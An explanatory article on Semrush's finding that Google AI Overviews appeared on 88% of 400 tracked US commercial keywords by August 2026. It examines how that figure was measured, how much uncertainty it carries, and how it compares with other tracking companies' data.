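# Semrush's finding that Google AI Overviews appear on 88% of commercial keywords

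## What AI Overviews are and how their spread is measured

An AI Overview is a summary that Google places on some search results pages, usually above everything else. A language model writes the summary, which comes with links to source pages. Google launched the feature in 2024 and now reports billions of users, but it does not publish how often overviews appear, and outside estimates vary widely. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found one on 13.7% of the trending searches they ran in the United States. Semrush, a marketing-software company, found one for 88% of the product-research phrases it was tracking, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds*. Both figures can be right because the two projects looked at different kinds of search and counted different things.

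### How Google makes one

When someone types "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" into Google, the results page shows ordinary links and perhaps some advertisements or videos. If there is an AI Overview, it normally appears at or near the top, under a small icon and a label. Google cuts long overviews short, and a "Show more" button opens the rest. Since May 2026, as 9to5Google reported, the button has also led into AI Mode, a more chatbot-like form of Google search in which the user can keep asking questions.

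Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives the fullest account of how AI Overviews are produced. A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, generates the text. It draws on the ranking systems that already order Google's links and on the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

Google's guide for website owners explains the process in more detail, using the example of a weedy lawn. In a step Google calls query fan-out, the model first generates a set of related searches, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The ranking systems then fetch pages for these searches from Google's index, its stored catalogue of the web. The model writes an answer from those pages, and Google attaches links to pages that support it. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented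 generation. A chatbot without it has to answer from what it learned in training.

An overview can link to a page only if the page is indexed and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a short extract. The page probably doesn't have to rank well for the phrase the user typed, since the fan-out searches also find pages that answer related questions.

Google also changes the models. Its Search news page now presents Gemini 4 Carbon as the new frontier model in Search, though Google does not say there that Carbon writes the overviews. Any measured rate therefore applies only to the month in which it was measured.

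### When one appears

Google's conditions for showing an AI Overview are that it should add something beyond what the results page already offers and that Google should have high confidence in the quality of the answer. Google describes the typical case as a person who wants to understand something quickly from a range of sources. The company's early documentation, which Search Engine Journal quoted, gave a similar description and added that people use the information to get on with a task.

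Google tries to keep AI Overviews off searches about highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. They may also be missing for current events and breaking news, where an answer can go out of date within minutes. Google also tries to limit them where the web has little good material, as happens with rare or nonsensical phrases. Overviews can still appear for health and money searches, but Google sets a higher bar for the sources and often has the overview advise the reader to consult an expert.

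Google has recently sounded more willing to show AI Overviews. Robby Stein, its vice president of product for Search, told The Verge in May 2026 that people will "reliably" see one if they ask a question in natural language, according to *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026), techyes' repost of The Verge's article.

All this describes Google's aims, but nobody can use it to predict whether a given search phrase will trigger an AI Overview. Xu and colleagues point out that Google doesn't publish its criteria, its thresholds for "high confidence", or its list of sensitive topics, so the only way to learn how the system behaves is to run a great many searches and look at the results.

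Google's free Search Console service shows website owners how their own sites do in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not how often Google shows an overview. One of its measures, impression share, is the fraction of AI responses on a group of related searches that included a link to the owner's site. This fraction leaves out searches that produced no AI response, so even if every website owner pooled their impression shares, they could not work out how often overviews appear.

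### From launch to 2.5 billion users

Google first tested AI Overviews with volunteers in Search Labs, its programme for experiments, and released them generally in 2024. Swipe Insight's *Google Releases Official Documentation on AI Overviews in Search Central* (2024) dates the first official guidance for website owners to May of that year. According to Xu and colleagues, overviews were available in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 by 2025 (a count that must include territories).

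The number of people using AI Overviews has grown as the feature has expanded to more countries. Google reported more than a billion users in March 2025. Two months later the figure was 1.5 billion a month, in 40 languages, according to Engadget's *1.5 billion people see Google's AI Overviews each month*, and by July 2025 Google was reporting 2 billion. At the developer conference in May 2026, Google's chief executive gave the company's latest figure, "over 2.5 billion monthly active users" (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) still gave that number in October.

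These are counts of people, so they provide very little information about how often overviews appear. Someone who sees one overview in a month adds as much to the total as someone who sees two hundred. The total also rises whenever Google opens the feature to another country, even if nothing changes for existing users. Overviews could have 2.5 billion users whether they appear on a tenth of all searches or on most of them.

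AI Overviews are also becoming harder to define. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. A summary at the top of an ordinary results page is still easy to recognise, but if overviews run into AI Mode, future studies will have to define more carefully where an overview ends.

### Keywords, searches and intent

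A tracking company repeatedly checks a list of keywords because, unlike Google, it can't see what people search for or what results they were shown. Each keyword is a fixed search phrase, often several words long, and the company checks it whether many people type it or hardly anyone does. The share of keywords with an overview can therefore differ greatly from the share of searches with one.

The share of keywords that show an AI Overview can differ widely from the share of searches that show one, because people search for some keywords far more often than others. In an invented list of two keywords, people search for "weather tomorrow" 99,000 times a month and "best raincoat for toddlers" 1,000 times. If Google shows an overview only for the raincoat keyword, half of the keywords have one, but only 1% of searches do. If it shows one only for the weather keyword, the share of keywords is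 still 50%, but the share of searches is 99%.

The first of these measures is keyword-weighted coverage and the second is volume-weighted coverage. For a list of $n$ keywords, let $a_i$ be 1 if keyword $i$ showed an overview and 0 if it didn't, and let $v_i$ be the estimated number of searches for it each month. Then

$$\text{keyword-weighted} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{volume-weighted} = \frac{\sum_i v_i a_i}{\sum_i v_i}.$$

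Semrush reports both, and its 88% is the keyword-weighted one.

The volume-weighted figure covers only searches for keywords on the list, so it is not the share of all Google searches that show an overview. If "weather tomorrow" was never on the list, its 99,000 searches are left out. The volumes are also estimates, and the calculation uses one check to represent every search for a phrase during the month, although Google may not have shown the same page each time.

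So the result depends heavily on who chose the list of keywords and what they put on it. Search marketers usually sort keywords into four kinds by intent, meaning what the searcher seems to want. People making informational searches want to know something ("why do leaves change colour"), while those making navigational searches want to reach a particular site ("chase login"). People making commercial searches are comparing or researching products before they buy; a typical example from Semrush's list is "keurig vs nespresso". People making transactional searches are ready to act ("buy nespresso pods").

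A searcher's intent is often clear from a single word or phrase, which marketers call a modifier. "Vs", "review", "alternatives" and "best ... for ..." all mark a keyword as commercial. Without a modifier, classifying a keyword is guesswork, because a person who types only "nespresso" might want the company's website, a new machine or the history of the capsule.

Search intent matters because Google describes AI Overviews as a way to pull together information from several sources. Comparing two coffee machines requires this, but a customer looking for a bank's login page has no use for a summary. By Google's account, a list of only commercial keywords should therefore produce a higher rate than a mix of all searches, and a high rate on such a list can't be generalized to searches overall.

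### How a tracking company checks a keyword

Software companies offered rank tracking before Google introduced AI Overviews. Rank-tracking software checks, every day or every month, how high a business's website appears in Google's results for the phrases its customers use. For each keyword, the software requests the results page that a searcher in a set country, on a set type of device, would receive. It then records the page's elements in order, including links, advertisements, and any map or video. When Google began adding AI Overviews, rank trackers began recording them too.

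Semrush tracked a fixed panel, meaning an unchanged list of keywords, so it could compare dates without the mix of phrases shifting. According to Rijo, it used its US desktop data and checked every month from September 2025 to August 2026 whether each keyword triggered an overview. The result therefore doesn't cover phones or other countries.

Recognising an overview takes some care. Xu and colleagues, academics at Washington University in St. Louis, have released their code and described their procedure in detail. Their program runs a real Chrome browser on Amazon's servers in Northern Virginia. Each search starts with a fresh profile, with no cookies or history, so that earlier searches can't influence the page. Google tries to block automated visitors, so the program types the phrase one character at a time with irregular pauses and hides the usual signs of automation. When Google demands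 proof that the visitor is human, the program puts the search back in the queue, up to 20 times.

Once the page has loaded and the network has been idle for half a second, the program searches for the overview. Google keeps changing the page's code, so the program looks for an icon of a particular size beside the text "AI Overview" rather than a fixed position in the code. It then clicks "Show more" and copies the full answer and its links. Xu and colleagues excluded seven cases in which the code contained a hidden message that no AI Overview was available for the search. A program that searched only for the words "AI Overview" would have counted those cases as overviews.

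Seven cases among 55,393 searches are too few to matter. The larger risk is that Google redesigns the page and a tracker stops detecting overviews, or starts detecting ones it used to miss. In a chart of monthly rates, a fault or repair in the tracker's software would look like a change in Google's behaviour. Using an empty browser profile makes the checks comparable, but most searchers have a history and many are signed in, so this kind of tracker doesn't see what Google shows them.

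### Who Semrush is

Semrush has sold software to marketers for more than 17 years. Its core business is search engine optimisation, which means getting a website to rank higher in search results, and it also offers tools for advertising, social media and public relations. Adobe completed its purchase of the company on 28 April 2026 and reported that Semrush had over 28 million users (Adobe, 2026).

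A growing part of the business is helping companies track how they appear in AI answers. In June 2026, Adobe introduced Adobe Brand Visibility, which combines Semrush's technology with its own and shows a company the questions for which AI tools recommend it and those for which they recommend a competitor (Adobe, 2026). Semrush's president, Levin (2025), had already made the case for this sort of product in *From search to discovery*, a Fortune opinion piece, arguing that companies should manage "AI visibility" as carefully as their reputation or market share.

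Semrush's finding that AI Overviews appear on 88% of commercial keywords helps advertise the company's tools, but that doesn't make the figure wrong. Its customers pay for accurate data, so getting basic counts wrong would put its main business at risk. Semrush's commercial interest is more likely to have influenced which keywords it studied and which number it put in the headline. That interest is a good reason to want independent measurements.

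Semrush owns some of the obvious places to look for confirmation of its finding. In October 2024 it bought Third Door Media, the publisher of Search Engine Land and MarTech, two of the best-known trade publications in search marketing (Semrush, 2024; Third Door Media, 2024). Both were to continue as standalone brands. When Adobe's bid for Semrush became public in November 2025, AdExchanger (2025) remarked on how odd it was that Adobe might end up owning a search-industry trade publication.

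Search Engine Land and MarTech very probably still share an owner with Semrush. Adobe's April announcement doesn't mention them, but Search Engine Land's author page for Karly Scott still carried a large sign-up box for Semrush in August 2026, and there is no sign that anyone sold the publications separately. An article in either one that repeats a Semrush figure is therefore not independent confirmation of it. PPC Land, which published Rijo's report, is a separate publication that Rijo founded and readers fund. But the report's coverage figures are Semrush's own, so it isn't a second measurement either.

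## The Semrush study of 400 keywords

The 88% figure comes from Semrush's *AI Overviews have nearly doubled across five commercial search modifiers*, published on the company's blog on 21 October 2026. Luke Harsel, who leads content for Semrush's product-led growth team, wrote the study with contributions from Nikola Manojlović. Semrush took 400 search phrases of the kind people type when choosing a product, checked each one every month from September 2025 to August 2026, and counted how many produced an AI Overview. Rijo, who reported the results a day later, fairly described the design as "narrow and fixed". Checking the same phrases each month makes the rise over the year fairly convincing, but their narrow range limits how far the 88% applies to other searches.

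### The keywords on the list

The keywords come from the banking, software and ecommerce industries and fall into five groups according to their modifiers. Rijo gives two of Semrush's examples for each group.

| Modifier | Semrush's examples |
|---|---|
| Alternatives | "sofi alternatives", "crowdstrike alternatives" |
| Best X for Y | "best credit union for car loan", "best smartwatch for women" |
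| Price or cost | "coffee maker under 100", "price antivirus software" |
| Reviews | "amazfit smartwatch review", "chase checking account review" |
| Brand vs brand | "keurig vs nespresso", "hubspot vs salesforce" |

Most of these look like searches by someone considering a purchase. Rijo goes further and describes them as the searches people run just before they buy. That seems right for "best credit union for car loan", but less obvious for "crowdstrike alternatives" (CrowdStrike sells security software), which an investor or a journalist might type as easily as a customer. The price group is also close to transactional searches, since someone looking for a "coffee maker under 100" may be about to order one. Semrush sorted the phrases by their wording, which is only a rough guide to what the searcher will do next.

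For each month, Semrush calculated the share of keywords in each group that showed an AI Overview, both counting keywords equally and weighting them by estimated search volume. Semrush separately examined which websites the overviews cited, including Zapier and YouTube.

### Coverage in September 2025 and August 2026

In September 2025, Google showed an AI Overview for 45.75% of the 400 keywords. By August 2026 the share was 88%. These are Semrush's figures for the five groups, as Rijo reproduces them:

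| Modifier | September 2025 | August 2026 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 48.44% | 82.81% | +34.37 |
| Best X for Y | 42.72% | 96.12% | +53.40 |
| Price or cost | 43.59% | 82.05% | +38.46 |
| Reviews | 30.14% | 89.04% | +58.90 |
| Brand vs brand | 63.41% | 86.59% | +23.18 |
| All 400 keywords | 45.75% | 88.00% | +42.25 |

AI Overviews became more common in every keyword group, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates narrowed from 33 percentage points in September 2025 to 14 eleven months later. Reviews went from the lowest rate to the second highest, while brand comparisons, which had started well ahead of the rest, ended up in the middle.

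Semrush's statement that the rate "nearly doubled" is accurate for the panel as a whole, where the August rate is 1.92 times the September one. But the increase varied a lot by group, with the rate almost tripling for reviews and rising by a little over a third for brand comparisons. The overall increase would have been larger with more review keywords and smaller with more brand comparisons. The mix has much less effect on the August rate, which would have been between 82% and 96% for any combination of these five groups.

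### The number of keywords behind each percentage

Semrush doesn't publish how many of the 400 keywords belong to each group, as Rijo points out. But it gives the percentages to two decimal places, which is enough to recover the counts because the groups are so small. The counts in this part are therefore reconstructed from those percentages.

The reviews group, for example, must contain at least 73 keywords to produce both 30.14% and 89.04%, since 22 of 73 is 30.14% and 65 of 73 is 89.04%. A group of 72 doesn't work, because 21 of 72 is 29.17% and 22 of 72 is 30.56%.

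The same calculation for the other groups gives minimum sizes of 64 for alternatives, 103 for "best X for Y", 39 for price and 82 for brand comparisons. Adding the 73 review keywords brings the total to 361, which is 39 short of 400. Doubling the price group to 78 makes up the difference and leaves its percentages unchanged. Every other group would have to grow by more than 39 to match its percentages again. So if each keyword belongs to just one group, only one set of sizes is possible.

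| Modifier | Keywords in group | With an overview, September 2025 | With an overview, August 2026 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 64 | 31 | 53 | 22 |
| Best X for Y | 103 | 44 | 99 | 55 |
| Price or cost | 78 | 34 | 64 | 30 |
| Reviews | 73 | 22 | 65 | 43 |
| Brand vs brand | 82 | 52 | 71 | 19 |
| Total | 400 | 183 | 352 | 169 |

The reconstruction used only the group percentages and the total of 400 keywords, yet the totals in the bottom row, 183 and 352, are exactly 45.75% and 88% of 400. This match would be unlikely if the group sizes were wrong. It is also mild evidence that Semrush did its arithmetic correctly.

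Reviews had the biggest rise in percentage points, which Semrush highlighted, but a group that starts low has more room to rise. Of the 51 review keywords without an overview in September, a net 43 had gained one by August, or 84%. "Best X for Y" keywords did so at a higher rate, with a net gain of 55 out of 59, or 93%, leaving only four without an overview. Brand comparisons come last on this measure too, at 63%, so their smaller rise isn't only because they started high.

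The five groups differ in size, and the largest, which also has the highest August rate, raises the total only slightly. Weighting all five groups equally changes the September figure from 45.75% to 45.66% and the August figure from 88% to 87.3%.

The counts also limit how far any one industry could fall below the overall rate. Banking is the obvious candidate, because Google sets a higher standard for searches about money. In August, only 48 of the 400 keywords lacked an overview. Semrush doesn't publish the size of the industries either, but if banking made up a third of the list and all 48 were banking keywords, about 64% of the banking keywords would still have had an overview. The true share is probably much higher, since it's unlikely that every software and ecommerce keyword had one.

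### What chance could explain

Each review keyword accounts for 1.4 percentage points, so percentages like 89.04% are less precise than they look. If Google had not shown an overview for two more of these keywords on the day of the check, the August rate would have been 86.3%.

Statisticians usually express this kind of uncertainty as an interval. Suppose that Semrush had drawn its keywords at random from some much larger collection. If $n$ is the number of keywords drawn and $\hat p$ the share of them with an overview, the 95% Wilson interval for the share in the whole collection is

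$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If someone took many random samples and calculated this range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. The Wilson version is more reliable than the simpler textbook formula when a sample is small or a share is close to 100%, and both conditions apply here.

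For all 400 keywords in August, the interval runs from about 84% to 91%. For reviews, it runs from 21% to 41% in September 2025 and from 80% to 94% in August 2026. The two review ranges are so far apart that chance in sampling can't explain the rise.

The ranking of the groups in August is much less certain. The intervals are 72% to 90% for alternatives, 72% to 89% for price, 78% to 92% for brand comparisons, and 80% to 94% for reviews. They overlap so much that the order of these four groups means very little. Five more overviews would have put the price group within half a point of reviews. Only "best X for Y", at 90% to 98%, looks likely to differ from most of the others.

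Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats each keyword as independent evidence. Google can change how it handles a whole class of phrases at once, which switches dozens of keywords together. Something like this seems to have happened soon after Semrush's last check. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) reports that the share of the company's branded keywords with an overview stayed near 27% for most of the month, then reached 90.5% on 27 September. If Google makes one decision about all "X review" phrases, 73 review keywords may provide little more evidence than ten would.

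### Commercial searches outside the panel

All of those calculations were based on the assumption that Semrush drew its keywords at random. Semrush built the list around three industries and five modifiers it had chosen, rather than drawing at random from all commercial searches. Even a random draw within those limits would represent only the searches that fit them.

The panel has no keywords about hotels, cars, plumbers, insurance or restaurants, unless a few were included under ecommerce or banking. It also has no phrases without a modifier, though people shopping for running shoes often just type "running shoes". The Wilson interval covers only chance variation in which keywords were drawn, so it doesn't account for the kinds of keywords missing from the pool.

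Suppose, for illustration, that phrases like those in Semrush's panel make up a fifth of all commercial keywords and that 88% of them have an overview. The overall rate is then about 58% if half of the remaining commercial keywords have one, and just under 90% if 90% of them do. The panel would show 88% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

The choice of keywords probably affects the result. In November 2025, Semrush found overviews for 15.69% of the more than 10 million keywords in its general database. Two months earlier, it had found them for 45.75% of the keywords in its commercial panel, nearly three times the share. Google may have changed something in between, but most of the gap surely comes from the different keywords on the two lists.

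Search Engine Journal reported that Peec, which tracks how brands appear in AI answers, found overviews for 87% of its sample, almost the same as Semrush's 88%. Peec's sample also consisted mostly of commercial research and product comparisons, and it excluded searches for a brand name alone. Search Engine Journal attributed the high rate to that selection. Together, the two results make it more believable that Google now shows an overview for most product-comparison phrases, but they don't show how often overviews appear for the commercial searches that both companies left out.

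Peec's figures also show that the American number can't be generalized to other countries. In its sample, 76% of searches within the European Union had an overview, compared with 90.3% of those outside it. In France the rate was zero, because Google hadn't launched the feature there.

Semrush could have studied more keywords. Three months before the panel study, Yudina and Skopec (2026), in *AI Overviews are expanding across commercial intent search [Study]*, had used the company's data to follow more than 600,000 keywords in ten industries. A person can read through a list of 400 and check that every phrase belongs, whereas software has to sort 600,000 and will misclassify some. But a small list depends much more on the judgement of the person who compiles it.

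Semrush is mostly careful about the scope of its 88% figure. The summary line on its page gives the figure as a share of "the commercial keywords we tracked", and the title mentions five modifiers rather than commercial search in general. When other people shorten this to "88% of commercial searches", they misstate the finding, because it describes only one list of keywords and counts phrases rather than searches.

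### The 97% figure

When Semrush weighted the August results by search volume, coverage rose from 88% to 97.08%. Both figures describe the same 400 results pages, so the keywords that triggered AI Overviews must have had a higher average search volume than those that didn't.

On average, a keyword without an overview had about 22% of the search volume of a keyword with one. The 48 keywords without an overview together had 2.92% of the panel's estimated searches, or about 0.061% each, while the 352 with an overview had 97.08%, or about 0.276% each.

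The same calculation works for any list. If $K$ is the keyword-weighted coverage and $V$ the volume-weighted coverage, then

$$\frac{\text{average volume without an overview}}{\text{average volume with one}} = \frac{(1-V)/(1-K)}{V/K} = \frac{0.0292/0.12}{0.9708/0.88} \approx 0.22.$$

If popularity made no difference, $V$ and $K$ would be equal and the ratio would be 1.

Google seems to have shown AI Overviews for nearly all the popular phrases on the list and left them out mostly for obscure ones. That fits with Google's statement that it tries not to show them where the web has little good material. More has surely been written about Keurig and Nespresso than about two brands that hardly anyone compares.

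The volume-weighted figure of 97.08% may be misleading, because search volumes are usually very uneven. A handful of famous brands might account for most of the searches on the list. Suppose that one keyword had 30% of the panel's search volume and had an overview. Without that overview, the volume-weighted figure would have been about 67%, while the keyword-weighted figure would have fallen only from 88% to 87.75%. The 97.08% figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the panel is that uneven. If it is, the figure depends on far fewer than 400 keywords, and the typical keyword with an overview may not be much more popular than the typical keyword without one.

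The volume-weighted figure is still the more relevant one for what searchers see. If the volume estimates are about right and each check was typical of its month, roughly 97 of every 100 desktop searches for these phrases in August brought up an overview. The keyword-weighted figure is better for judging how broadly Google applies the feature, because no single phrase can dominate it. Semrush put this lower number in its summary line, which suggests it wasn't only looking for the most alarming statistic.

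### The months between and after

Semrush ran twelve monthly checks over eleven months. The September and August rates don't show how the panel's rate changed in between. A steady climb of about four points a month would give the same two figures as a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

If the rate climbed steadily, August continued a trend, and a business might reasonably expect further increases. If it jumped, Google probably changed a rule and could change it back. DemandSphere checks its keywords daily, so it could date the September 2026 jump in branded searches to a particular weekend. Monthly data would show that jump only as a difference between two points, and would miss a brief surge or dip between checks.

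The starting month also affects the size of the rise. In Semrush's general database, the share of keywords with an overview fell from 24.61% in July 2025 to 15.69% in November. The panel's first check was in September, when Google seems to have been showing overviews less often. If commercial keywords followed the same pattern, a panel that began in July would have started higher and risen less, though product comparisons may not have followed the general trend. The September start affects the claim that the share "nearly doubled", but not the 88% measured in August.

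British data also point to a sharp change on shops' websites since August, as Paine (2026) reports in *AI Overviews Climb. E-commerce Sites Now Exposed. (UK Data.)* for the search-data company Sistrix. He measures a website's exposure to AI Overviews, which is roughly the share of its visibility in Google that comes from results pages with an overview. For the outdoor equipment retailer Go Outdoors, exposure rose from 21.5% on 31 August to 87.4% on 9 November. Semrush's panel covers a different country and ends just before this rise, so its 88% is not a measure of the rate in December 2026. If American shopping searches changed in the same way as British ones, the contrast between Semrush's chosen phrases and other commercial searches may already be smaller than it was in the summer.

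### Semrush's interest and the value of a fixed list

The study leaves out phones and other countries, and it has no data on clicks, website traffic or sales. Semrush's count is the same whether a shopper reads the overview, scrolls past it or opens one of its links. The study therefore can't support any claim that overviews take customers away from businesses.

Semrush has a reason to want people to draw that conclusion, because it sells AI-visibility tools. Offers for these tools surround the study on its web page, including one that reads "See how AI platforms talk about you". Semrush also promoted the study to the press, and Rijo received emails pitching it on the day of publication and the day after.

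Semrush's commercial interest is more likely to have affected its choice of comparison phrases, where the companies that buy its software have the most money at stake. Nothing here suggests that anyone invented the numbers. Anyone in the United States can type "keurig vs nespresso" into Google and see whether an overview appears, and rival tracking companies have their own records going back to 2025.

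Semrush did, however, get one important thing right by keeping the list the same. Tracking companies are always adding keywords to their databases, and the additions can create a false trend. Suppose 20 of a database's 100 keywords have an overview. If the company adds another 100, mostly long questions, and 90 of those have one, the rate jumps from 20% to 55% without Google changing anything. When the rate rises on a fixed list, Google must have started showing overviews for keywords that didn't have them before, unless the tracking software got better at spotting them.

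The protection is incomplete if the company chooses the list after seeing the results. Semrush keeps old data, so it could have assembled the panel in the autumn of 2026 and favoured phrases with a new overview, which would have exaggerated the rise. There is no sign that Semrush did this. An independent team could check by choosing a few hundred comparison phrases from another company's archive, without looking at the results first, and seeing whether the rate rose by a similar amount.

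Because the study followed the same keywords, the rise is also much harder to attribute to chance. The totals show a net gain of 169 overviews, but some keywords may have lost theirs. At most 48 did, since only 48 had no overview in August. In that case, all 217 keywords that lacked an overview the previous September must have gained one, so gains would still outnumber losses by more than four to one. If Google had been switching overviews on and off at random, with gains and losses equally likely, a split that uneven would practically never occur. Even for brand comparisons, the group that changed least, the worst case is 30 gains against 11 losses.

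## Large keyword databases

A list of 400 keywords is very short by the standards of search marketing. Companies that sell search data check millions of phrases on every sort of subject, and several publish the share that brings up an AI Overview. Their figures run from 6.49% in January 2025 to more than 80% in November 2026. Much of that difference is a real increase, but the lists cover different countries and kinds of search, so the figures can't all go on one trend line.

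### Coverage since January 2025

The most detailed series for 2025 comes from Semrush's general database. Semrush (2025) checked more than 10 million keywords and found an overview for 6.49% of them in January. By March the share had doubled to 13.14% of keywords on US desktop, according to Goodwin's Search Engine Land article, *Google AI Overviews now show on 13% of searches*. The share reached 24.61% in July and then fell to 15.69% in November. If Semrush kept the list the same, Google showed overviews for over a third fewer keywords in November than in July.

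Other companies' lists gave broadly similar results that year. In May 2025, Conductor's *AI Overview Analysis & Study of 118M Searches* (2025) counted overviews for 16.5 million of 118 million keywords, or 14%, up from about 10 million a month earlier. Ahrefs, another seller of search data, put the share at 21% late in the year. The differences must come from the choice of keywords, the date, or the software that detects an overview. They are too large to be due to chance, because a random sample of 118 million keywords would give the share to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

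BrightEdge, which sells search software to large companies, reported in February 2026 that overviews had gone from roughly 30% to 48% of its tracked queries in a year. Its starting point was far above the 6% to 13% that Semrush measured in early 2025, so BrightEdge was probably tracking more of the phrases that attract overviews. The difference between Semrush's 15.69% and BrightEdge's 48% therefore doesn't show that coverage tripled in three months. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Surges Across 9 Industries* gives a more informative figure, 58% growth within BrightEdge's own list, with the strongest expansion in education, which started at 18%.

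The highest figure for a large mixed keyword list comes from the UK. On 11 November 2026, Paine reported that over 80% of one million UK keywords had an overview. These are the keywords behind SISTRIX's Visibility Index, which measures how prominent a website is in Google. The rate in Germany had only just passed 50%, though it had also risen quickly. PPC Land gave SISTRIX's German figure as about 17% in August 2025, and SISTRIX's *AI Overviews in Germany*, an analysis of more than 100 million keywords, put it at around 20% in early 2026.

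| Source | Keywords checked | Date | Share with an overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | Over 10 million, US | January 2025 | 6.49% |
| Goodwin | Over 10 million, US (Semrush data) | March 2025 | 13.14% |
| Conductor | 118 million | May 2025 | 14% |
| Semrush | Over 10 million, US | July 2025 | 24.61% |
| Semrush | Over 10 million, US | November 2025 | 15.69% |
| Ahrefs | General database | Late 2025 | 21% |
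| BrightEdge | Its tracked queries | February 2026 | 48% |
| Paine | 1 million, UK | November 2026 | Over 80% |
| Paine | Germany | November 2026 | Just over 50% |

All of these figures are shares of keywords, although people often report them as shares of searches, as Goodwin's headline does. The two can differ greatly. In a 2025 study, Ahrefs found 55.8 million overviews among 590 million search terms, or 9.46% of keywords. Stan Ventures' *AI Overviews Now Showing for 54.6% of Search Queries, Ahrefs Study* gives the share of searches as 54.6%. If the second figure is the first weighted by search volume, the average keyword with an overview had about 11.5 times as many searches as the average keyword without one. A person using Google in 2025 could therefore have seen overviews on far more than 9.46% of their searches.

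### A share of overviews or a share of keywords

Goodwin's article also reports that 8.69% of the queries that triggered overviews in March 2025 were commercial. It is easy to misread this figure as the share of commercial keywords that triggered an overview, and then compare it with the 88% from Semrush's panel.

The share of commercial keywords that have an AI Overview can differ from the share of keywords with an overview that are commercial. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 keywords, 200 are commercial, 100 have an overview, and 9 are both. The first share is then 4.5% and the second is 9%.

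| | With an overview | Without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 9 | 191 | 200 |
| Other | 91 | 709 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 keywords with an overview, 9 are commercial, which is 9%. Of the 200 commercial keywords, the same 9 have an overview, which is 4.5%. To get from the first percentage to the second, you need to know the overall coverage and how much of the list is commercial:

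$$\text{commercial coverage} = \frac{\text{commercial share of overviews} \times \text{overall coverage}}{\text{commercial share of all keywords}} = \frac{0.09 \times 0.10}{0.20} = 0.045.$$

Semrush's December 2025 update is easy to misread in the same way. Semrush writes that commercial queries were "up from 8.15% to 18.57%" in the year to October 2025, with transactional queries at 13.94%, navigational at 10.33% and informational at 57.1%. These four figures add up to 99.94%, so they are shares of a single total. Coverage rates for four separate groups of keywords would add up to about 100% only by coincidence. Comparing the 18.57% with August's 88% therefore doesn't show that commercial coverage almost quintupled in ten months.

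Google showed overviews for more informational keywords over 2025, even though the informational share of overviews fell from 91.3% in January to 57.1% in October. In January, informational keywords with an overview made up about 5.9% of the whole database (91.3% of 6.49%). In the autumn they made up about 9%, if November's overall coverage is close enough to October's. Commercial keywords with an overview grew much faster from a very small base, rising roughly sevenfold from about 0.4% of the database to 2.9%.

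Companies also disagree on what counts as informational. Ahrefs found that 99.9% of overviews appeared on informational keywords, while Semrush found 57.1% at about the same time. The gap is too wide to come from the choice of keywords alone. Ahrefs probably lets a keyword have several intents, so that "keurig vs nespresso" can be both informational and commercial. These differences make it hard to compare breakdowns by intent from different companies.

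The same confusion affects claims about popular and obscure keywords. Most keywords in any large database are obscure. Semrush reports that nearly 60% of keywords with an overview had 100 or fewer monthly searches, but this doesn't support its conclusion that overviews show up most often on low-volume queries. Ahrefs compared overviews with what was normal for its database and found them more often than expected on popular queries, which is compatible with Semrush's 60% figure.

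### How far the 88% extends

Semrush's July 2026 study comes closest to testing whether the panel's result holds for commercial keywords in general. Yudina and Skopec tracked 600,000 keywords in ten industries from November 2025 to April 2026, using US desktop data. Semrush's software classified the keywords by intent. It labeled "Peet's cold brew vs Starbucks cold brew" as commercial, along with "Dunkin iced coffee flavors", which has none of the panel's five modifiers. It labeled "Pickup truck for sale" as transactional.

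Over the six months, the share of commercial keywords with an overview grew by an average of 71%, while the share for transactional keywords fell by 5%. This supports the panel's finding that Google was expanding overviews in product research, and the idea that Google treats people comparing products differently from people ready to buy. However, transactional coverage rose by 80% in computers and electronics and by 46% in news.

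Growth of 71% means that the share was multiplied by 1.71, which doesn't show how large it was before or after. The clearest figure for the share itself is in food and drink, where only 14% of commercial results pages had an overview, far below 88%. Food and drink was also the only industry where the share was higher for transactional keywords, at 16%.

For the other industries, the growth rates at least limit what the starting levels could have been. Commercial coverage in finance rose by 231.25%, the most of any industry, to about 3.3 times its starting level. Since no share can exceed 100%, finance must have started at 30% or less in November 2025. Rises from 16% to 53% and from 8% to 26.5% would both fit the figure exactly. The same reasoning puts the starting level at no more than 48% for computers and electronics, which grew by 108%, and no more than 57% for games, which grew by 77%.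 For transactional keywords, food and drink was one of the two highest industries in April, along with internet and telecom. If its 16% is the April figure, the other eight industries were at or below 16%.

The July study by Yudina and Skopec divided each industry's keywords into four tiers by what advertisers pay. Among the top tiers, jobs and education had the highest rate of AI Overviews, at just over 60%. At least in spring, even this most exposed part of the study was well below the panel's August rate.

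Semrush's panel included banking and software phrases, so it may also have leaned towards the industries where overviews were spreading fastest. In the July study, overviews grew fastest in finance and in computers and electronics. They might have spread less across a panel of food, sports and hobby phrases, even with the same five modifiers.

Yudina and Skopec suggest that overviews are most common where people take a long time to decide. Choosing a bank or a holiday can take weeks of reading, which a summary can shorten, while choosing a restaurant may take less than an hour. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and games don't fit it very well. Another explanation is that overviews are rarer where Google already has something better to show. Semrush made this argument about real estate and shopping, where maps, local listings and advertisements already give people much of what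 they want, and it could apply equally to restaurants.

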